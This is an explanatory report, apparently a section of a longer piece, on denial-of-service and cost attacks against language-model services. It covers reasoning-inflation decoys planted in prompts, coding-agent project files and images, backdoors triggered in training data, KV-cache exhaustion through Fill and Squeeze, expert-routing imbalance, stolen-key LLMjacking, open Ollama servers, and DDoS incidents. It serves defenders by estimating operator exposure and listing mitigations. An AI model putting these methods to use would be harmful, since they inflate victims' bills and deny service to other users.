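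A puzzle that works well as the whole prompt may do little when the model has another question to answer. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on factual questions given to OpenAI's o1 model, reasoning rose by only about 12%.

OverThink's largest reported increase is 46-fold, from about 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440, when o1 answered questions about short passages of text. When the questions came with long web articles, the increase was only 13-fold, from 570 tokens to 7,150. The decoy added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens across all five sets of questions, but the factor varied because the ordinary questions needed different amounts of reasoning. To estimate its exposure, the shop should therefore add about 7,000 tokens to each affected request instead of multiplying its bill by 46.

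The answers mostly stayed correct, so a customer who reads only the final text would see nothing wrong, but they would notice the delay. At the chatbot's speed of 0.03 seconds per token, 7,000 extra tokens would take three and a half minutes.

The decoys also worked in files that coding agents read, such as project descriptions and stored instructions. The largest average increase in reasoning tokens was 4.3 times for OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 times for Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7 times for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. The abstract gives a figure of 17 times, but it doesn't appear in the detailed results. The agents' finished programs still passed all their tests. Most of Codex's extra tokens were not reasoning tokens. Its other output grew from about 2,700 to 9,900 tokens, as coding agents under attack created extra files to solve the decoy.

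Decoys can also be visual. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant details to images, such as unusual art styles or text in another language, and asked simple questions about the main object. Reasoning grew 1.5 times for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 times for GPT-5 and 2.7 times for Kimi K2.6. These increases are smaller than those from verbose images, but the method needs no access to the model and worked on much newer models.

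An attacker can target a robot with a camera by placing text where the camera will see it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) found that the text had to make the task appear to need more reasoning, because arbitrary signs did not reliably lengthen the model's output. Certain words in the first 32 tokens of output tended to signal a long response. The attack uses these words to test candidate texts with little compute, and a monitor could perhaps use them to stop a response early.

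Another route is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker may be able to do this by adding examples to a model's training set. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists several such attacks, including BadReasoner and BadThink, which make reasoning models think excessively when they meet the trigger. Ordinary tests may miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. The shop would run this risk if it fine-tuned its chatbot on data from strangers or downloaded a model that someone else had fine-tuned. BitHydra, another attack in the survey, changes individual bits of the stored weights instead of the training data.

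### How much of the increase comes from the length limit

If an attack always runs to the server's length limit, a limit of 8,192 tokens and a normal answer of 300 give an amplification factor of

8,192 ÷ 300 ≈ 27.

With the same prompt and model, the factor falls to 3.4 if the operator lowers the limit to 1,024 tokens. If the operator raises the limit to 32,768, as a reasoning model might require, the factor can reach 109, provided the output still runs to the limit.

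Not every attempt succeeds. If a share *s* of responses reaches the limit *L*, and the rest have the normal length *n*, then

amplification factor ≈ *sL*/*n* + (1 − *s*).

With a limit of 8,192 tokens, a normal length of 300 and a success rate of one half, the factor is about 14.

Dong and colleagues' results show the effect of the limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the average combined length of Samantha's prompt and response roughly quadrupled, from 232 to 944 tokens. With a limit of 4,096, it grew to nearly 13 times its original length, from 314 to 3,952. The second result is the top of Engorgio's reported range, and Samantha was the only conversational model they tested at the higher limit. AutoDoS had a larger effect on GPT models than on most others, probably in part because their limit was twice as high.

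The attacks still lengthen responses, because ordinary prompts seldom reach the limit. With a 4,096-token limit, 2% of Samantha's ordinary responses reached it, compared with 95% under attack. This share is a better measure of an attack's strength than the amplification factor, and operators can combine it with their own limit and normal answer length to estimate how much extra output an attack would cause. The limit also hides how long the output would have continued. For example, *ThinkTrap*'s 4,096-token results don't show whether a response would have stopped at 5,000 tokens or continued indefinitely.

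The limit explains less of the results for GPT-5 and OverThink, where average outputs stayed well below the usual maximum. Those results depend more on how the model responds to a problem, which can change with each new version. Most of the evidence comes from models that providers have since replaced, and even Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are no longer their makers' newest models.

Kumar and colleagues' tests include the most recent model, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Under the same kind of attack, it produced about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 from early 2025. GPT-5 produced 3,610, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini, although both used about 560 on ordinary questions. The researchers conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. But o1, older than all four, produced 7,150, so the trend depends on which model the comparison starts from.

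## When one customer's requests delay everyone else's

A resource-heavy request delays other customers only if it uses something they also need. On a shared server, that can be memory for the KV cache, the bandwidth for reading that memory, a place in the admission queue or, in some models, time on one particular chip. A very long answer may add only a few milliseconds to other customers' waits while there is enough of each resource, but they can wait for minutes when one runs out.

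### How many long requests fill one chip

Long answers mainly use up KV-cache memory, because a running request keeps everything it has stored until it finishes. The earlier calculation of memory per token follows a general formula:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number.

The 2 is for keys and values. "KV heads" is the number of keys (and of values) that each layer stores for a token, and "head size" is how many numbers each one contains. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a published configuration of 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. With two-byte numbers, each token needs

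2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes.

Suppose this model runs on an L40S, an Nvidia accelerator with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the server software can use up to 90% of that, or about 43 gigabytes. The model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, and temporary data from its calculations perhaps another two. The remaining 25 gigabytes can hold about 170,000 tokens. That is enough for about 100 of the shop's parcel conversations at 1,700 tokens each, but only 21 requests of 8,000 tokens or five of 32,000.

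The cache also takes time to read. At each decoding step, the chip reads the model's weights and the cached tokens of every running request. An L40S can read at most 864 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 19 milliseconds and reading a full cache takes another 29. Every customer's answer can therefore take two to three times as long when the cache is full as when it is nearly empty, even if nobody has to queue.

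Queues add to the time a request takes, and this delay rises sharply as a server nears full capacity. In the simplest textbook model, with random arrivals and one server, the average time in the system is the service time divided by the idle share of the server's capacity. A request that needs one second takes two seconds on average when the server is 50% busy, 10 seconds at 90% and 20 seconds at 95%. A small amount of extra work can therefore cause long delays at a busy hour but almost none at night.

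An attack can add work without adding requests. Gu and colleagues identify the attack mentioned earlier that roughly doubled demand on a busy cloud service as GateDrain. It targets systems that classify easy images on the user's device and send uncertain ones to a shared cloud model. Slightly changing the images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46% to nearly 100%.

### Why a long answer may delay nobody else

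In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang and colleagues argue that most attacks that lengthen outputs do little harm to other customers. They reason that, with continuous batching, an attacker's very long answer occupies one place in the batch while shorter requests keep passing through the others.

A new customer then loses at most a share of the time the server spends reading the attacker's prompt. For a batch with *B* places, the average increase in another customer's TTFT is

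added TTFT ≤ prefill time of the attacker's prompt ÷ *B*.

If the prompt takes 100 milliseconds to read and the batch has 16 places, the increase is about 6 milliseconds. The formula doesn't include the length of the attacker's answer, so the increase is the same whether the model writes 1,000 tokens or 100,000.

A very long prompt could still delay other customers while the chip processes it. Many servers prevent this with chunked prefill, which splits the prompt into pieces and processes them between other customers' decoding steps. Chunked prefill doesn't save memory, however, because the cache still has to hold data for every token of the prompt.

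Wang and colleagues tested the argument with Qwen3-8B on an L40S, using a batch size of 16 and prompts from LoopLLM, the attack that traps models in repetitive output. Even when half to three-quarters of requests were malicious, ordinary users' TTFT rose by only about 3–6% and their TPOT by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%. In measurements on the chip, the step that reads the KV cache took longer as the cache grew, but most other steps did not.

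The formula holds only if the batch has free places and the cache has free memory. It also describes a single long request, whereas many long requests could occupy every place. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when memory runs short, because by the arithmetic above, 16 requests of 8,000 tokens each would need room for 128,000 tokens, and the chip can hold about 170,000. The result shows that continuous batching protects other customers when the server has spare memory.

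### What happens when the memory runs out

Wang and colleagues' own attack, Fill and Squeeze, aims to use up that memory. The attacker first fills the KV cache with long outputs, then sends smaller requests to keep it at its limit. The harm comes from how the scheduler handles a full cache. The researchers studied vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, with its default settings.

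By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, the scheduler stops there and doesn't check whether a later request would fit. Suppose the cache has room for 2,000 tokens and the first request is a 6,000-token document. The shop's 1,500-token parcel question would fit, but it must wait behind the document until other requests finish and free enough memory. This delay, called head-of-line blocking, can happen even when the chip has plenty of computing capacity left.

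When running requests need more memory than is left, vLLM preempts the most recently admitted one, deletes its cache and puts it back at the front of the queue. If that request belongs to a customer whose conversation has reached 6,000 tokens, the server later has to recompute the cache for all 6,000, even though the attacker may have triggered the preemption with only a few more tokens.

Wang and colleagues calculate that the time to recompute a request can grow with the square of its length. They present this as an upper limit because modern software avoids some of the work. Instead of recomputing, older versions of vLLM could copy the cache to the computer's main memory, which takes time proportional to the request's length.

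The two problems can reinforce each other. A long request that returns to the front of the queue needs a lot of free memory before it can resume, and everyone behind it waits until then. If the cache stays nearly full, the server may soon preempt the same request again.

### How long other customers waited

The main experiments used vLLM 0.11.2, released in late 2025, on a single L40S GPU. Ordinary users sent short instructions at random intervals to one of three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues compared Fill and Squeeze with three attacks that only lengthen outputs: Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack, which disguises parts of a question so the model has to decode them before answering. They tested Fill and Squeeze both with ordinary requests for long texts and with ExtendAttack's prompts. The table shows the mean TTFT of ordinary users in seconds, averaged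 over five runs.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ordinary text | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

With ordinary text, Fill and Squeeze made the mean TTFT about 75 times as long on Qwen3-8B and more than 740 times as long on Gemma. Answers also appeared more slowly once they had started, and the average TPOT on Qwen3-8B rose from 35 to 194 milliseconds. Reading a full cache would add only about 29 milliseconds, so most of the increase probably came from preemptions. At the researchers' example prices, each run cost the attacker less than a dollar.

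Delays were distributed differently on the two models. On Qwen3-8B, the mean TTFT was 11 seconds but the 99th percentile was 400 seconds, so a small share of users waited several minutes, which raised the mean. On Gemma, the 99th percentile was 168 seconds, not far above the mean of 98, so long waits were common. One reason may be that Gemma's larger weights leave less memory for the cache.

Head-of-line blocking seems to have caused more of the waiting than preemption did. LoopLLM triggered 3,414 preemptions on Gemma and raised the mean TTFT to 3.5 seconds, while Fill and Squeeze with ordinary text triggered 1,367 and raised it to 98 seconds. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the "fill" stage alone caused about three times as many preemptions as the full attack but less than a third of the delay. An operator who monitors only preemption counts could therefore misjudge how long customers are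 waiting.

### Evidence that long outputs are enough

The same table contradicts the broader claim that attacks on output length are "largely ineffective" against modern servers. ExtendAttack alone raised the mean TTFT above 10 seconds on two of the three models, and on the DeepSeek model it did more harm than Fill and Squeeze did with ordinary text. When users sent Qwen3-8B reasoning tasks instead of short instructions, ExtendAttack alone raised the mean TTFT to 20 seconds, compared with 28 seconds when Fill and Squeeze used the same prompts.

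Memory pressure explains most of this conflict. Engorgio caused no preemptions on any of the three models and barely affected time to first token. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack caused between 89 and 3,414 preemptions, which shows that they filled the cache at least some of the time. Long outputs can therefore delay other customers without any special strategy if enough of them run at once. The advantage of Fill and Squeeze is that it usually causes more delay for less money. Memory pressure may also explain why *ThinkTrap*'s small test server nearly stopped working at ten long requests a minute.

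Wang and colleagues also ran the attacks on SGLang, another open-source serving program. On Gemma, LoopLLM alone produced a mean TTFT of 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze. They suggest that SGLang is easier to fill because it sets aside room for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request. It can therefore turn new customers away while some of its memory is still empty.

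The Gemma figures for SGLang are hard to interpret, though, because the results include no baseline without an attack. Even with Engorgio, which had no effect on the same model under vLLM, the mean was 201 seconds, so the server may already have been slow under its ordinary traffic.

In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) report harm from far fewer malicious requests. Their attack adds a short prefix to a question so that a reasoning model begins its answer with a phrase expressing doubt, which makes it more likely to keep reconsidering its reasoning. The method also favours prefixes that keep the model's attention on the opening phrase and make the model less certain about each next token. One version needs full access to the model, while another searches for a prefix by querying the model.

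On school mathematics problems, the attack increased the average output of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 31.5 times, from 424 to 13,346 tokens. It only about tripled the output of QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. Prefixes developed on a small open model roughly doubled the output of OpenAI's o3. The query-based version made DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, write 12 times as much on school mathematics but only about three times as much on harder tasks, which need long answers anyway.

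To measure the effect on a service, Miao and colleagues ran the seven-billion-parameter model under vLLM on one Nvidia A800 and sent it 20 requests a minute. When 10% of the requests carried the attack, the time to first token (TTFT) became two to three times as long, and each answer's generation speed fell from about 80 tokens a second to below 60.

This increase seems more likely to come from the number of running requests than from a full cache. In a related experiment, also with 10% attack traffic, the average TTFT rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds while only 17% of the cache was in use. The average number of running requests rose from 2.2 to 17.4. On a busier server, a new request has to wait for the current decoding step to finish and then share the next one with more requests. In the paper's other tests, TTFT generally rose with the number of running requests, although there were exceptions.

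The two papers' results differ much less in absolute terms than their ratios suggest. Miao and colleagues measured an increase of 18 milliseconds from a very low baseline. In the LoopLLM test, an increase of 3–6% would be about 5 to 9 milliseconds if the normal TTFT was close to the 150 milliseconds in the main experiments. A chatbot user would not notice either delay. The drop from 80 to 60 tokens a second is easier to notice, but it adds less than a second to a 200-token answer.

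Waits become much longer when memory or places in the batch run out. Miao and colleagues raised the share of attack requests in steps to 100% and found that the server became severely congested when long answers filled its cache. The calculation for the L40S suggests that about twenty simultaneous long answers are enough to cause this on one chip running an eight-billion-parameter model, and fewer if ordinary customers already occupy part of the cache.

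### When a server is vulnerable

Wang and colleagues limit their claims to servers where all customers share one cache, no customer has a quota, and the scheduler admits requests strictly in order. Fair queueing, a memory quota for each customer, or letting small requests go ahead of a large one that doesn't fit would weaken the attack. These settings can change between versions of vLLM, so operators need to check the version they use.

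Extra memory also helps. When the researchers spread the model across four chips instead of two, the delay fell considerably, and with eight chips an attack of the same strength no longer worked. Eight L40S chips have about 13 times as much room for the cache as one, because together they store only one copy of the weights. By the earlier arithmetic, an attacker would have to keep about 270 requests of 8,000 tokens running to fill it, instead of 21.

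But a provider with eight chips normally uses them to run a larger model or serve more customers, and extra chips protect against the attack only if they leave memory unused. Wang and colleagues used traffic patterns from a real service and found that the attack cost up to 40% less at busy times, because ordinary customers had already filled part of the cache.

The effect of the attacks also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B's TTFT did not increase under any of them. The researchers attribute this to a limit of 8,192 tokens and to the model often ending its answers early. The early endings are probably the main reason, because a few dozen requests of 8,000 tokens would still fill the chip's memory.

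The delay also depended on the type of traffic. Mean TTFT on Qwen3-8B under attack was 11 seconds with short instructions and 2.6 seconds with longer everyday conversations. None of these experiments attacked a commercial service. Large providers have many servers and their own scheduling software, so the delays in the table are evidence about small installations with default settings, such as a company's own vLLM server.

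### When too many tokens need the same chip

Mixture-of-experts models have another weak point, which adding chips can make worse. These models use a router to divide tokens among subnetworks called experts, and large services often place the experts on different chips, an arrangement called expert parallelism. The chips work at the same time, but all of them must finish a layer before any can continue. If most tokens go to experts on one chip, the other chips sit idle until it finishes.

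Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RepetitionCurse* that highly repetitive prompts have this effect. The router treats similar tokens alike, so it sends nearly all of them to the same experts. Developers train these models to spread tokens evenly, but this doesn't guarantee an even spread for text unlike the training data. The attack needs no access to the model's internals and mainly slows prefill.

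The model's design limits the delay. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, has eight experts in each layer and sends each token to two of them. With one expert on each of eight chips, a chip normally processes a quarter of the tokens. In the worst case, two chips process all of them while six do nothing, so the expert calculations take four times as long. The other parts of prefill don't slow down, so prefill as a whole takes less than four times as long.

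Huang and colleagues measured the effect on their own server with eight Nvidia A800 chips. When attack prompts made up half of a batch, Mixtral's time to first token was 1.61 times as long as usual, and ordinary customers in that batch waited just as long as the attacker. When attack prompts filled the whole batch, it was 2.48 times as long as usual, which delayed ordinary customers waiting for the next batch.

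Models with many small experts were less affected on the same number of chips. For Qwen3-30B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, TTFT rose by 12–22% on eight chips but was 1.5 to 2.2 times as long on 32. Spreading a model over more chips to gain memory may therefore help protect a provider against a full cache, but it may also make uneven routing a greater risk.

Providers can also move popular experts onto separate chips. In a simulation of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 chips, this reduced the researchers' measure of imbalance by 37%. It didn't help Llama 4 Scout, which sends each token to a single expert. If every token needs the same expert, whichever chip holds it has to do all the work.

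The 3.06-times slowdown that other papers often quote for Mixtral comes from a different experiment, which measured delays to the researchers' own prompts, not to other customers' requests. Huang and colleagues sent a commercial service 100 attack prompts and 100 ordinary prompts of equal length, spacing them out to avoid disrupting the service. The attack prompts took 25.8 seconds on average to produce a first token, compared with 5.3 seconds for the ordinary ones, a factor of 4.9. The quoted 3.06 is the lower end of that factor's statistical margin of error. Uneven routing can make Mixtral's expert calculations at most four times as slow, so something else, such as queueing or caching, probably contributed to the average difference.

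## Floods, stolen keys and runaway bills at the API endpoint

Much of the abuse that companies have recorded needs no clever prompt. An attacker can flood an endpoint with requests, run up charges on a stolen API key, use a server that its owner left open to the internet, or use up the quota or budget behind someone else's application. These attacks often overlap, since a thief with a stolen key also uses up the owner's quota, but they harm different people.

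| Abuse | Who suffers | Who pays | What a legitimate user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request flood | The provider and all its customers | The provider, for bandwidth and wasted computing; a business, if the requests come through its application | Timeouts, error messages or closed sign-ups |
| Stolen credentials | The owner of the key or cloud account | The owner, for every token | Often nothing, until the quota runs out or the owner cancels the key |
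| Open server | The server's owner and its intended users | The owner, for electricity, hardware or cloud rental | Slow answers |
| Used-up quota or budget | The business that runs the application, and its customers | The business, up to any spending cap | Normal service, then refusals |

### Where a flood does its damage

A flood usually comes from many machines at once, which makes it a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. A network flood fills the provider's internet connections with junk data, so the shop's requests never reach the queue and the accelerators may sit idle. In a common method called reflection, the attacker sends small queries to public servers, such as time servers, and forges the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. This traffic never reaches the model, so it adds nothing to anyone's token bill.

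A flood of well-formed requests can reach the queue and the chips. If the requests come from free accounts, the provider bears the cost. If they come through the shop's public chat window, they carry the shop's API key, and the provider can't easily tell them from real questions about parcels. The shop's rate limit then protects the provider's other customers but blocks the shop's customers along with the attacker.

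### From a stolen key to a paying customer

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials or open servers to consume someone else's model capacity. The security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024 in *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), which described thieves who had taken cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites.

The thieves then had to find out which AI services the credentials could access. Their script could check ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the model platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, without requesting any real answers. On Amazon's platform, it sent a deliberately invalid request, because the type of error shows whether the account can use the model. A failed request generates no text, so the owner is unlikely to notice it on a bill, but it leaves an unusual error in the account's log.

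The thieves also checked whether the owner was recording prompts and answers. They seem to have shared access through an open-source program called OAI Reverse Proxy, which rejects Amazon keys that have this recording turned on. Recording may deter some thieves as well as help to catch them.

A reverse proxy is a server that accepts requests and passes them on to another service. Here it uses a pool of stolen keys to send customers' requests to the model, so customers get answers without seeing a key. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a proxy where 30 days of access cost $30. Its statistics page showed 2.2 billion tokens used in about four and a half days. Sysdig estimated that the keys' owners would owe almost $50,000 for that usage.

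That estimate is probably too high. It prices tokens at the average of the input and output rates, as if half of them were the more expensive output tokens. The proxy had handled 132,651 prompts, averaging about 16,700 tokens each, so an even split would mean answers of about 8,000 tokens, and few chat answers are that long. Most of the tokens were more likely earlier conversation that users' programs sent again with every message. The proxy's own tally, which priced every token as input, came to $21,868, and the true bill was probably closer to that.

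One victim may have borne most of the cost. Claude 3 Opus, which the proxy reached through Amazon, accounts for nearly $39,000 of Sysdig's estimate, and the proxy listed only one Amazon key at the time. The proxy may have used other Amazon keys earlier and dropped them when they stopped working.

Sysdig also estimated that a month of round-the-clock abuse would cost between about $7,000 and almost $13 million, depending on the provider. These estimates deserve little weight because Sysdig got the underlying prices by asking ChatGPT.

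The sellers keep up with new models. One developer added DeepSeek-R1 to a version of the proxy the day after the model's release, and another proxy held 55 DeepSeek keys. Much of the demand that Sysdig found came from online communities that use models for role-play and sexual content. These buyers want a working service, and any harm to the keys' owners is a side effect.

### Scanning for servers that ask for no key

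Attackers don't need a stolen key to use a server that doesn't require one. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) traced a supply chain that starts with such servers. Their employer, Pillar Security, ran honeypots, decoy servers that record whoever tries to use them.

The supply chain has three stages. First, programs scan for model servers without authentication, which are easy to find through public search engines that catalogue connected devices. Other machines then check which models each server offers and how good the answers are. These checks came two to eight hours after the scans on average. Finally, a marketplace sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency.

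Cohen and Fogel link the testing machines to the marketplace through shared infrastructure. Their link to the scanners is weaker because it rests on timing, and they acknowledge that the marketplace's operators may just be reading other people's scan results.

The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The total shows how quickly an open server attracts attention, but it doesn't measure victims or losses. It also includes sessions from what the researchers consider a separate group, which accounted for 60% of the traffic by late January. That group was looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools. It seemed more interested in breaking into companies' internal systems than in using models for free.

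### How many servers are open

Many of the open servers run Ollama, a free program for using language models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. In January 2026, *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries.

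Far fewer servers were open at any one time. The scans covered 293 days, and 36% of the servers appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for three-quarters of all sightings. Of these, about 5,000 were reachable 87% of the time on average. The total may also count some machines more than once, because many were on home or office connections, whose addresses can change.

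Some exposed servers may not answer a stranger's prompt either. For *Ollama Drama*, an earlier and smaller count, Censys found 10,600 exposed servers and sent each two harmless questions. About 1,500, or 14%, answered at least one. The two studies counted differently, so that percentage can't be applied to the later total of 175,000, but that total is clearly an upper estimate of how many servers an attacker could use.

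The owner of an open server pays for the electricity and hardware while a stranger gets the answers. The owner's own questions may also take longer to answer. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common. A home computer's graphics card usually has much less memory than the accelerators in the earlier experiments, so fewer long answers would fill it. Strangers can also try to crash an open server by exploiting its bugs.

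The SentinelOne figures measure exposure, and there is much less evidence of how often anyone abuses these servers. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports one case of abuse. In June 2026, Sysdig saw an attacker using someone else's misconfigured AI server to build hacking tools.

### Two hundred thousand requests in two minutes

The largest recent case with technical details comes from CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*. In May 2026, an attacker obtained a long-term access key for a company's cloud account. The cloud provider initially refused the attacker access to its AI models because the company had never filled in a required form describing how it would use them. The attacker created temporary credentials with administrator rights and then, CrowdStrike believes, logged in and submitted the form. Brucato had warned two years earlier that such forms slow attackers down but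 don't stop them.

The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before the provider's rate limits took effect. After that, only a few requests reached the logs. Most of the requests varied widely in length, model and region, and CrowdStrike concludes that they probably came from customers of a resale service. Others contained only about one token and went mainly to one large model, probably to check that the service was still working.

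The number of requests is a poor guide to the bill, because many of them produced error messages and token quotas could have stopped many others. Brucato reported a 2024 quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. Under that quota, two minutes would have covered only about 600 requests the size of the shop's parcel question. Shivam (2026) notes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike gave no final cost. If the company had real customers on that account, they would have faced the same rate limits as the thief.

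CrowdStrike also reports that cost harvesting was the most common technique in MITRE's "Impact" category, which made up 8% of the AI-related techniques it observed in the year to June 2026. But CrowdStrike's example for the category is LLMjacking for profit, which MITRE would call resource hijacking, so the statistic is weak evidence that many attackers intend to cause financial harm.

### How large the bill can get

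A provider's quota sets a ceiling on what a thief can spend. The largest possible daily bill is

tokens per minute × price per token × 1,440 minutes × number of regions.

Brucato used Amazon's quota of 500,000 tokens a minute for the Claude 2 model and its prices of $8 per million input tokens and $24 per million output tokens. With equal amounts of input and output, the average price is $16 per million. An attacker who used the full quota in four regions would cost the account's owner

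500,000 × $0.000016 × 1,440 × 4 = $46,080 a day.

The total would be $23,040 if every token were input and $69,120 if every token were output. The $46,000 figure that writers on LLMjacking often quote is a worst case Brucato calculated, not a loss anyone suffered.

The prices and the quota date from 2024, and the model is long out of date. At the example rates Wang and colleagues used in 2026, $0.50 and $1.50 per million tokens, the bill under the same quota could reach $2,880 a day. Prices and quotas differ between models and accounts, so operators need to use their own figures in the formula.

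Lower prices don't make the attack less severe relative to the shop's normal spending. If the chatbot answers 2,000 parcel questions a day, each with 1,500 tokens of input and 200 of output, it would cost $33.60 a day at the 2024 prices and $2.10 at the lower ones. The worst case is about 1,400 times as much at either set of prices, because the ratio depends on how much of its quota the shop normally uses. A shop that requests a quota far above its needs, to be safe on busy days, lets a thief run up a larger bill.

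The quota also limits how many customers the shop can serve. At 500,000 tokens a minute, one region can handle about 290 parcel questions a minute. If an attacker uses up the whole quota, the chatbot returns errors to customers even though the provider's servers are working normally. At the 2024 prices, an attacker using all four regions would run up charges of $32 a minute and reach a $100 daily spending cap in just over three minutes.

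An attacker can do the same without a key by sending questions through the shop's chat window. The total depends on how many questions the shop's website accepts. That limit is often looser than the shop realises, because the provider counts all of the shop's visitors as one customer.

### The floods against OpenAI and DeepSeek

OpenAI's status log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), records an outage that began shortly after noon, California time, on November 8, 2023. OpenAI announced a fix within 40 minutes, but the outages continued. Nearly eight hours after the first entry, OpenAI said it was dealing with an "abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It declared the incident resolved the next afternoon.

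Users had little way of knowing this. A reporter quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT confirms outages caused by DDoS attack* had a paid subscription, but ChatGPT said they had reached their limit. Others saw a "too many requests" error, which normally means the customer has sent too many.

OpenAI also had trouble telling an attack from a surge of real users. It had just announced several new products, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that week that the outages came from unexpectedly high interest in them, according to The Stack. OpenAI's engineers had made the opposite mistake when ChatGPT launched a year earlier, when they took a surge of real users for a DDoS attack.

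Dark Reading's *ChatGPT* (2023) reported that a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and gave political reasons. OpenAI named no attacker. The group's claim is weak evidence, because anyone can claim responsibility once an outage is public.

DeepSeek (2025) opened an incident log on the evening of January 27, 2025, Chinese time. Less than three hours later, it reported "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, but said existing users could log in as usual. The company announced several fixes before closing the incident on February 8, but never said what kind of attack it was.

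NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) reported five floods against DeepSeek between January 20 and 27, two aimed at the chat service's address and three at the API's. Most of the traffic came from reflection. The Chinese security company XLab, as quoted in Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025), said that the attackers later added web requests sent through proxies. On January 30, at least two botnets (networks of hijacked computers) joined in. The "100 times" in the headline refers to attack commands, not traffic volume. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the two companies' accounts broadly agree.

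The floods don't fully explain the outage. DeepSeek's log begins more than three hours after the start of the last flood NSFOCUS had recorded, and floods against the API lasted 35 minutes on average. Other kinds of attack traffic or the ordinary demand that followed DeepSeek-R1's launch a week before may also have contributed. An attack and a rush of new users can easily coincide, because publicity attracts both.

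NSFOCUS goes further and infers a "professional team" from the timing and choice of targets. It lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia as the main sources of the attacking traffic. In a reflection attack, though, the attacker tricks other servers into sending the traffic, so their locations reveal almost nothing about who the attacker is.

No AI provider seems to have publicly confirmed a flood against its own service in 2026. Floods may still have occurred, because a provider that absorbs one without an outage has little reason to announce it.

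### Telling an attack from an outage

AI services often fail without being attacked. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports data from Downdetector, a website where users report outages. A day counted as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The data don't give causes, but disruptions are common enough that an attack is a poor first guess when a chatbot stops responding.

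Demand alone can cause an outage. When Claude's website and apps failed in early March 2026, Anthropic cited a week of "unprecedented demand", according to Carrier Management (2026). Businesses that used Claude's models in their own systems were unaffected, so the shop's chatbot would have kept working.

Protection against floods can also cause an outage. On July 23, 2026, one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers disrupted traffic to and from one region by making an error during network maintenance. OpenAI (2026) reported that services had begun to recover after three and a half hours when the supplier's automatic DDoS protection set off a second wave of disruption. Full recovery took another three hours. The protection may have mistaken the returning traffic for a flood. Anyone who saw only that the DDoS protection had activated could have concluded that there was an attack.

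On September 3, 2026, users reported problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini almost simultaneously. Tothemaonline's *Αποκαταστάθηκαν σε μεγάλο βαθμό τα προβλήματα σε ChatGPT, Claude, Grok και Gemini*, a Greek news report, noted that unrelated services had trouble too, which fits a fault in something the companies share better than a coordinated attack on AI companies. It listed cloud data centres, internet routing and the domain name system among the possible causes. OpenAI cited a routing error, and no provider reported an attack.

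It is less clear whether attacks caused DeepSeek's disruptions in October 2026. IBTimes Australia's *DeepSeek Down?* reported that during one of them, DeepSeek said on its status page only that it was investigating the cause. The article also mentions "server busy" errors in recent months, which suggest a lack of capacity but could equally result from a flood. The length of the outages is also uncertain, since one tracker counted 67 minutes of disruption in 30 days while another recorded a single incident of two hours and 45 minutes on October 1. The attacks of January 2025 make another one plausible, but they are not evidence that an attack caused the October 2026 disruptions.

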